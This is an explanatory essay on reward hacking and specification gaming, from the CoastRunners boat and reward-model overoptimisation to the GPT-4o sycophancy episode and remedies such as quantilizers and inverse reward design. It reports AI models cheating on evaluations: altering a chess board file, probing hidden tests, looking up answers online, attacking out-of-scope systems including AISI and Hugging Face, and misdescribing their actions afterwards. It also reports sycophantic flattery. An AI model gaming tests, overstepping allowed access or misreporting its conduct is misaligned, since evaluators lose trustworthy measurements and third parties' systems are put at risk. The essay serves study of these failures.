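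An agent can also interfere with the measurement. If the owner scores the vacuum cleaner by how clean the floor is, and the machine covers the camera that checks the floor, the score is false even though the scoring rule is fine. Language models have done something similar at chess. TIME reported in 2025 that researchers had models play against a strong chess program, and that OpenAI's o1-preview, in a losing position, altered the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. Over hundreds of trials, without any hint from the researchers, o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 11% of the time.

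Finally, an agent can learn the wrong aim from a correct measure. Suppose the manufacturer accurately scores the vacuum cleaner by how much of the floor is clean, but all the dirt in the training rooms lies under tables. The machine may learn to clean under tables instead of cleaning up dirt. In a home with crumbs by the sofa, it will then clean the floor under the table, which is already clean. The measure would give it a low score there, so it isn't gaming the measure. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and more varied training rooms would help more than a better measure. Wang and colleagues list it among the terms closely related to reward hacking. That grouping is understandable, because an observer who sees only the bad behaviour may not be able to tell which failure caused it.

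Exploiting and tampering can also be hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels: padding answers with features that evaluators like, such as length; faking the reasoning behind an answer; manipulating the judge; and changing the tests, logs or tools the score depends on. Changing the tests is plainly tampering, but flattering a human judge could count as either, depending on whether one treats the judge's approval as the rule or as the instrument.

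### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known early case, a simple exploit by an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect racing ability, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

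The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Clark and Amodei report that no one could have scored as much by completing the course in the normal way, so an agent that raced properly would have done worse at the task it was assigned.

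DeepMind (2020) classed the targets as a shaping reward: points given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such points can change which behaviour is best, unless the designer builds them in a particular way. A safe version would give the boat points for each metre of progress and deduct the same number for each metre of retreat, so a full circle back to the same spot would earn nothing. The targets had no such deduction, so the boat gained points on every circle.

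### When larger agents did worse

The boat was a single anecdote. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested more systematically whether gaming gets worse as agents become more capable. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings and trained agents whose neural networks varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

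Some of the rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. Others replaced a goal with a different quantity, such as using average speed instead of commuting time, or measured only part of the area that mattered. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents got less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, as larger agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

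One of the sudden drops came from the proxy that led cars to block slip roads in Laidlaw and colleagues' later experiments. Pan and colleagues found that small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. Stopping can produce a higher average speed, which the proxy rewarded. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 21 cars then travel at 28, the average speed is 28. If it stays put, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) ÷ 21 = 28.6.

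The other settings are less clear-cut. In a simulated pandemic, larger agents brought in restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from restricting people before they could see much illness, though some health officials would welcome the result. In the diabetes setting, larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented. They defined the true reward by the cost of treatment, so this counts as a worse result, though it isn't worse for a patient who wants the safest treatment.

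In an Atari game, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored higher, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

The drops were sudden, so a designer who tried only the smaller networks in the traffic setting would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues also tried several detectors that flag an agent for behaving differently from a trusted one. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%, every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

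### How far to trust a learned reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so the reward in training comes from a reward model that predicts human ratings. Finding out how long this training keeps improving the answers would require people to keep judging them, which is expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human judges by using one reward model, the "gold standard", in their place. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its judgements. They then optimised answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, and checked the results with the gold standard.

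The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold score:

gain in true quality = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far the chatbot has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it had. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, figures chosen only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

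| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

Whatever the constants, the formula implies that the whole gain is lost once the chatbot has moved about 2.7 times as far as it had at the peak. A developer who stops somewhat late therefore loses only part of the benefit, but the proxy score gives no signal to stop.

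Gao and colleagues also found two less expected results. Larger chatbots gave better answers and gained less from the training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones, and the peak came at about the same distance. So larger agents weren't more prone to gaming here, unlike in several of Pan and colleagues' settings. The usual penalty for straying from the earlier model also didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance, so in this set-up it seems to have done little that stopping sooner wouldn't have done.

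The gold standard was itself a program, so the experiment shows how one model's judgement diverges from another's, and real people may differ. Later work suggests that the same curve appears in some newer methods, which train the chatbot directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4 judging how often the chatbot's answers beat human ones. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. However, Karwowski and colleagues found the pattern in only about a fifth of their artificial worlds.

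### The GPT-4o update

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users found the new version sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

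OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of a model's sycophancy to a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

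Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Weight on users' thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The same answer wins at any weight below one third, so raising the weight from 20% to 30% doesn't change the result. Just above one third, training starts to favor the other answer.

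OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before launch. The model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a launch tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because the model seemed popular in a trial with a small number of users, a decision it later called wrong. The metrics for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the trial partly measured the same user approval that training had pushed the model to seek, and flattery would have improved the results of both.

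OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and it called this account an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, OpenAI said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Three answers from one test

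Gaming can also spoil tests of what an AI system can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In some tasks, the model used its submissions to find out about hidden tests, and in another it extracted code that contained the expected answer.

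The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The spread is so wide because a time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. Without cheating, it succeeds at three and fails at three, and it cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. At 30%, these tasks are beyond the model's horizon, and at 50% they are exactly on it. At 70%, the horizon lies somewhere among longer tasks, of which METR has few.

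No rule for scoring these attempts is clearly right. The usual rule, which counts cheats as failures, denies a model credit for a real ability when it cheats on a task it could have done honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them can bias the sample, because if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the attempts that remain are the ones that were going well. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

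METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. The test built to answer that question therefore didn't settle it, though METR's judgment may well be right. METR also warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

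METR took some comfort from the fact that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI had shared incidents of its own. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better.

### Every model tried

The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a broader check of its own cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model has to attack a simulated computer system, within stated limits, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside those limits or breaks an explicit rule. Another AI system checked the records of each attempt for cheating. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this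 check can miss cases.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat some of the time. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the testing software for answers. One test was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model taking it kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the infrastructure of the institute, AISI. This set off a security alert but did no damage. This fits the bug-fixing example, in which a shortcut is most attractive when honest work earns nothing.

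More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's comparison. This does not necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, who changed the size of an agent but kept its reward and training method the same. AISI compared finished products whose makers had trained them in different ways, and it concludes that the details of training, including training in good conduct, matter a great deal. Its figures count attempts to cheat, so a stronger model that cheats equally often may still succeed more often or be harder to catch.

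Asking the models about their behavior was not a reliable check. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. The reasoning they wrote as they worked often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

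AISI says its staff review records by hand before publishing capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in those results. Reviewing the records can keep an attempt to cheat from ruining a test.

Rates also vary with the test and with what counts as cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records for models that had solved any of 40 cybersecurity tasks by finding the answer online. It found three cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5, one involving o3 and none involving the other models it checked.

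### Benchmarks that score the wrong thing

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, built an agent solely to exploit weaknesses in how benchmarks work. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100%, or very nearly, on six of eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents, about 98% on another and 73% on the last. The team blames poor isolation, meaning that the agent being tested can reach the system that scores it.

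That result shows what a system built to cheat could score. It doesn't show that any published score is false, because companies' models weren't built to do this. But they could plausibly cheat anyway. Buntz also cites METR's 2025 finding that every recorded attempt involved reward hacking on certain research tasks where the model could see the scoring program.

Benchmarks can also be wrong when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real faults in public software, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by cleaning up an earlier benchmark. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 tries. At least six engineers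 looked at each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet some models were passing problems that should have been nearly impossible. OpenAI identified 31 that GPT-5.2 had solved, equivalent to 6 percentage points. The likely reason is contamination, meaning that the training data included the problems or their solutions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of the original repairs. So the benchmark understated ability on some problems and overstated it on others, and nobody could tell from the total score how far the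 errors cancelled out.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on that benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks in one review, while engineers found 249 in another. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

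The 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so even a model that solved every sound task must have passed at least 56 broken ones to reach that score. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a model can happen to satisfy an overly strict test. Others probably come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers thought was the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

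### Narrow metrics or faulty tests

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026) that developers train models relentlessly to do well on imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, which produces what he calls distorted intelligence. He suspects that each new target also distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, because developers adjust the whole model every time instead of building a separate one for each job. In his main example, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it."

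The evidence that shortcuts spread from one task to another supports him, as does AISI's conclusion that training shapes cheating more than raw ability does. He admits that nobody can know whether each new target distorts the whole model. GPT-4o also doesn't fit the word "narrow" well, because OpenAI had broadened its reward by adding a signal. That addition seems to have made the model worse, and the weights mattered as much as the number of things measured.

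Others think the problem is mostly bad engineering, which people can fix. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, describes one benchmark that marked correct actions wrong because a website had changed, and another that stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them. A checklist for benchmark builders would catch both faults. Hao Wang also wants clearer specifications and more careful design.

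Repairing a benchmark clearly helps. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, and found no case in which a model could recite a complete solution. But Verified was already a repaired benchmark, with three reviewers per problem, and Pro lasted about five months as its recommended replacement. Fixing a test also doesn't stop a model from flattering its users.

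Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* raises a different objection, questioning what even a flawless benchmark would measure. Results on a perfect set of bug-fixing problems would not show whether a model can do a software engineer's job. The recommendations in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, address this question, starting with defining what the benchmark is supposed to measure and ending with justifying the claim that it does so. Even then, a score depends partly on the set-up. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research group Epoch AI found that changing only the software that gives a model its tools could move its SWE-bench Verified score by up to 15 points.

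The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and have driven progress despite their faults. In 2012, according to the same article, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying pictures, and set off the boom in the methods that researchers still use. A few wrongly labelled pictures would hardly have changed the neural network's win.

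A flawed benchmark can still put models in the right order. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks reject every correct answer, and two models solve 80% and 60% of the rest. They score 56 and 42. Both scores are too low, but the better model is still ahead. But if the weaker model has memorised the expected answers to 20 of the broken tasks, it scores 62 and comes out ahead. So the order is reliable only if the flaws affect all the models about equally, and METR and AISI both found that cheating varies a lot between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, its horizon would be more than 20 times as long as that of Opus 4.6.

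## Ways to choose better measures, and their limits

OpenAI replaced a flawed coding benchmark with a better one, then stopped recommending the replacement about five months later. Other designers can expect similar trouble, because each known remedy addresses some of the ways a measure can fail and does little about the others. It therefore helps to know which failure one is trying to prevent.

The easiest remedy is what Manheim calls pre-gaming, in which designers imagine how somebody could raise the score without doing the job, and then change the measure before it takes effect. Five minutes of this would probably have exposed the flaw in the measure that led the vacuum cleaner to dump dirt. But designers find only the tricks they can think of, and a learning program tries many more. Their fixes can also do harm. For example, counting teachers' hours in class discourages them from preparing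 lessons. If the school then requires fixed hours of preparation as well, teachers can no longer choose whatever helps their pupils most.

### Several measures at once

A school that judges itself half on reading and half on arithmetic gives science, art and sport a weight of zero. Manheim argues that even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to cut that subject. Adding such measures addresses the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed, in which an optimiser depletes whatever its score omits.

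Extra measures also reduce the effect of luck. When value and luck vary equally, luck accounts for half of a high test score. Averaging two such tests with independent errors reduces luck's share to a third.

Extra measures help much less if they share a weakness. Pupils who cheat in arithmetic can cheat in science too. Every new test also takes time away from lessons, and a complicated measure is harder to check. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What AI Can Teach Us About Designing Better KPIs* describes how JPMorgan Chase relied on a sophisticated model of trading risk. Spreadsheet errors made the risk look half as large as it was, traders manipulated the prices that went into the model, and the bank's risk managers lacked the tools to detect either. The bank lost more than $6 billion in 2012.

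A weighted sum of several measures is still one number, and an agent can raise it by doing worse on one measure to do better on another. Suppose a taxi dispatcher earns a point for each completed trip and loses half a point for each rider in the outskirts who gets no car. In the time it takes to serve one of those riders, a car could complete three trips in the centre. Staying in the centre earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points and going to the outskirts earns 1, so the dispatcher never serves the outskirts. If the penalty is 3 points, staying in the centre earns nothing, so the dispatcher always serves the outskirts first. The dispatcher's preference switches at a penalty of 2 points. Whatever the penalty, it has no reason to serve 80% of the outskirts and use its other cars in the centre.

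Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, traces such difficulties to independent goals that can't be reduced to one another. A manager can look at a separate figure for each goal instead of adding them up, which also exposes some misleading totals. Suppose one taxi company serves 90% of requests in the centre and 60% in the outskirts, and another serves 92% and 65%. If nine tenths of the first company's requests come from the centre but only half of the second's do, their totals are 87% and 78.5%. The second company looks worse overall even though it is better in both places. But separate figures often don't produce a ranking, so somebody has to decide what matters more.

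### Limits on what an agent may give up

Instead of choosing a penalty, the taxi company could require the dispatcher to serve at least 80% of riders in the outskirts, and let it maximise completed trips while meeting that requirement. Extra trips in the centre then couldn't make up for serving too few riders in the outskirts.

Developers can build a similar limit into AI training. *IR³* (2026) describes a method for language models that splits the learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects exploitable features. Training then raises the first part while holding the second under a ceiling, using a penalty that grows whenever the model exceeds the ceiling and shrinks once it is back under. The method depends on splitting the reward correctly, because the ceiling doesn't limit an exploit that was misclassified as quality.

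People also tend to go right up to a limit. Regulators capped airline crews' working hours, and airlines then tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. Manheim thinks crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours. Jiang and colleagues' taxi dispatcher had little reason to reduce unpopular trips further once it was under its limit on them.

Minimum targets use the same idea to weaken the pressure on a measure. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that a customer service team should have to resolve 85% of inquiries within 24 hours but get no reward for exceeding that. It contrasts this with Wells Fargo, whose staff opened millions of unauthorised accounts under pressure to sell eight products to each customer. The level of the target matters, but even a moderate one puts strong pressure on cases near the threshold, which is where English ambulance services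 altered their recorded response times.

### Secret, random and late rules

People can't easily game a measure they don't know about. Manheim recommends secrecy when people understand the goal but can't guess the measure. They gradually work it out as they see who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best for a measure that the designer uses once and then changes, like an exam with new questions each year. Managers may also leak the measure if the results reflect on them, as managers at San Francisco's airport did.

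One of two ways to randomise a measure is to choose its weights by chance. Suppose a worker can gain 10 points by gaming punctuality, and the employer will toss a coin to decide whether to count punctuality or quality. On average the worker gains 5 points, the same as if the employer had announced that each would count for half. Random weights therefore deter a worker who dislikes risk, but not one who cares only about the average.

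The other is to check a random sample of cases. If a driver can collect a £5 bonus for a fake trip, and the platform thoroughly investigates one trip in 50, a £300 fine makes faking a trip cost £6 on average. The platform can afford careful investigations because it needs so few. There is good evidence that random checks work in taxation: MIT Sloan Management Review cites research in which each dollar spent on random audits brought in up to $6 through deterrence, and audited taxpayers stayed more honest for at least five years. But it is easier to audit someone's taxes than to establish how well they taught a class, because the law defines what each person owes.

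Manheim's other suggestion is to settle part of the measure after the work is done, for instance by dropping any component that people have obviously gamed. If they know beforehand that this may happen, they have less reason to game it. But a manager could then pick criteria that favour a friend, so Manheim suggests settling only part of the measure this way and having someone without a direct stake make the choice. Settling it afterwards also delays feedback, which makes it less useful for improving the work.

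All these methods reduce fairness in some way. Two people may do the same work and get different rewards, and nobody can challenge a rule they can't see. A £300 fine for a £5 fraud is also harsh on an honest driver accused by mistake. Manheim holds public authorities to a higher standard of fairness than private firms, and the EU's new directive will limit how much a platform can hide from its drivers. A reasonable compromise is to publish everything that counts and keep secret only when and where the checks will happen.

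### Quantilizers

Stopping early is one way to limit optimisation pressure. Another is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts from a source of actions that people trust, such as plans by human dispatchers. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original source.

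Suppose one human plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the measure rates above every other plan, and that the other plans' scores follow a bell curve.

| Plans kept | Average score of an ordinary chosen plan (standard deviations above the human average) | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top half | 0.8 | 0.02% |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| Only the highest | the highest available | 100% |

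Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds half as much to the score as the steps before it, but multiplies the risk by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone who takes an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is probably safe, even though nobody has inspected it.

*Embedded Agency* also asks where the trusted actions would come from. If human dispatchers neglect a district, a quantilizer that copies them will probably neglect it too. The risk of disaster also grows with repetition. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% and makes 1,000 separate decisions has a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% for the human dispatchers. MIRI warned that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

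Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Let k be the average harm from the trusted actions that is missing from the score. If the score never leaves out anything good, the quantilizer's unrecorded harm is at most k/q, so with k = 1 and q = 0.1 it is at most 10. The bound gets worse when the score also omits benefits. Suppose 90% of the trusted actions have an unrecorded benefit of 5 points. If the unrecorded effects of all the trusted actions still average −1, those of the remaining 10% must average −55. That 10% may be the actions with the highest scores, in which case the quantilizer will choose among them.

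Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot got points for leaning forward, though the real aim was to travel far without falling. A program that maximised the flawed score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers that learned from human play beat the maximisers in all three games. Plain imitation of the human players did somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, and only the strictest quantilizer clearly beat it in the third. These results are more modest than Carey's claim in the summary that quantilizers outperformed the alternatives. The theory had offered a guarantee only for pinball, which wasn't the game in which quantilizing did best.

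In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moves around a small grid on which one faulty square displays a reward of 1 but is worth nothing. The goal squares display 0.9 and are worth 0.9. Ordinary learning programs couldn't overcome the fault, but quantilizing helped. The test favors quantilizing because an agent only needs to accept slightly less than the highest displayed reward.

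### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for leaving familiar situations is a method of the same kind, and researchers have tested several similar methods on recent models. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compared clean training runs with runs in which a model learned to exploit shortcuts. The direction in which training changed the model shifted much more in the runs with shortcuts. They then restricted training to directions taken from a clean run. On mathematics problems, this delayed the shortcuts and preserved more of the model's real ability. A delay does not prevent shortcuts, but it is useful if somebody is monitoring the training and can stop it.

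Developers can also reduce the pressure on a measure after training. Keeping the highest-scoring of many answers tends to select an overrated one, so *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting points for uncertainty about unusual answers. An answer that scores 9 with an uncertainty of 4 then ranks below one that scores 8 with an uncertainty of 1. Good answers that are unusual also lose points.

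Another option is to choose at random, favouring answers with higher scores. With three answers that score 10, 9 and 5, a setting that favours high scores fairly strongly might choose them 73%, 27% and less than 1% of the time, and a weaker one 40%, 36% and 24%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but one that favoured high scores only very weakly lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best for every kind of scoring error. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation, which seems fair.

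### Judgement and revision

A human judge can notice things that a formula leaves out. In Manheim's example, programmers rate each other's work, so a colleague who writes sloppy code quickly isn't rewarded for it. But people can flatter their raters, and rating takes time away from work. If colleagues share a fixed pot of money, they also have a reason to mark each other down.

An organisation can keep its numbers but use them only to decide where to look. For instance, it can find out who is struggling and pair them with someone who is doing well, without tying anyone's bonus to the numbers. But it may be hard to keep such a measure from becoming a target. England's phonics check for six-year-olds began as a way to find children at risk of reading badly, and according to Manheim it quickly became a way to grade teachers and schools.

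People also need to review the measure itself. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Intel long judged its processors by clock speed. In the late 1990s it found that increasing the speed further made chips run hot and use a lot of power while adding little computing performance, so it added measures such as energy efficiency. Automatically reviewing a measure whenever a team keeps beating its targets would focus attention on the scores most likely to overstate real performance. Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. OpenAI, for example, launched a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

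Revision may work less well when the judge is an AI model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model and its evaluator adapt to each other during training and often end up with the same blind spots. They say that a model can learn to manipulate even graders that follow written criteria. A developer who keeps rewriting the criteria therefore still needs a check that neither the model nor the grader has influenced.

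### The written reward as evidence

All the remedies so far leave the agent pursuing a score that somebody wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works there, so the reward is good evidence of what they want in those situations but very little evidence of what they want in others.

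In one example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and doesn't think to mention lava in its reward. A robot that follows this reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice was likely to write a reward to the extent that it produced good behaviour on her test maps:

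probability of the written reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in testing)

The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards she might have meant from the reward she wrote. If she had wanted the robot to drive on grass, the reward she wrote would have led to behavior she didn't want on the test maps, so the robot concludes that she probably didn't want this. But those maps contained no lava, so every possible value for lava fits what she wrote equally well, and the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

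The robot's route depends on how it handles this uncertainty. Suppose crossing a square of lava saves time worth 1 point, and the robot assigns equal probability to the lava being worth −20, 0 or +20. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises its average score drives across to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst plausible case, in which crossing scores −19, so it goes round.

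They tested the cautious robot on maps that were 5% lava, and it entered lava much less often than a robot that took the reward literally. They also gave it two sensors that had always agreed in earlier testing but disagreed about lava, which one took for grass and the other for the target. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target, while the cautious one headed for a target that both sensors recognised. It coped even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square. Every method did worse when a program had already labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because that program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

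The cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask its designer questions. They used only simple rewards that add up a value for each feature, and they assumed that designers make independent mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, makes clear that the robot must start with a range of possible true rewards. If none of them penalises lava, the robot can't infer that Alice might object to it.

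The coding agents in Liu and colleagues' tests also did better when they treated an instruction as evidence. But doing so doesn't supply the information missing from the instruction, and the agents still failed most of the tasks.

### Machines that stay unsure

Russell proposes designing machines to be uncertain about their objective from the start. In what he calls an assistance game, a person knows what they want, and a machine has to achieve it without having that information. The machine begins with a range of possibilities and narrows it by observing what the person does and says. The person may also act partly to teach the machine.

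This gives the machine a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose it estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the machine instead proposes the action, and an owner who knows the action's true value switches the machine off in the bad case, the average is 8. Disabling the switch would therefore halve the expected value.

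The argument depends on how well the owner judges and how uncertain the machine is. If the owner makes the wrong choice a third of the time, consulting them is also worth only 4, so the machine gains nothing by it. A machine that is 99% sure the action is good loses by consulting an owner who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. So a machine that has become confident in the wrong objective may have no reason to defer to its owner.

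Russell also points out that people's actions are an unreliable guide to what they want. If a machine watches someone lose at chess and assumes they played perfectly, it might conclude that they wanted to lose. So the machine needs a realistic model of how people make mistakes, which is itself hard to write down.

### Feedback is a proxy too

Learning the objective from people replaces a written proxy with a learned one, which can also be wrong. In Dragan's example, a person wants to overcome an addiction but gives a thumbs down when an assistant discourages them from giving in, so the assistant learns to encourage the addiction. Wang and colleagues say that all the usual sources of reward for language models are also imperfect proxies. Human ratings can favour an authoritative tone, an AI judge has its own blind spots, and an automatic test may check the final answer but not the reasoning.

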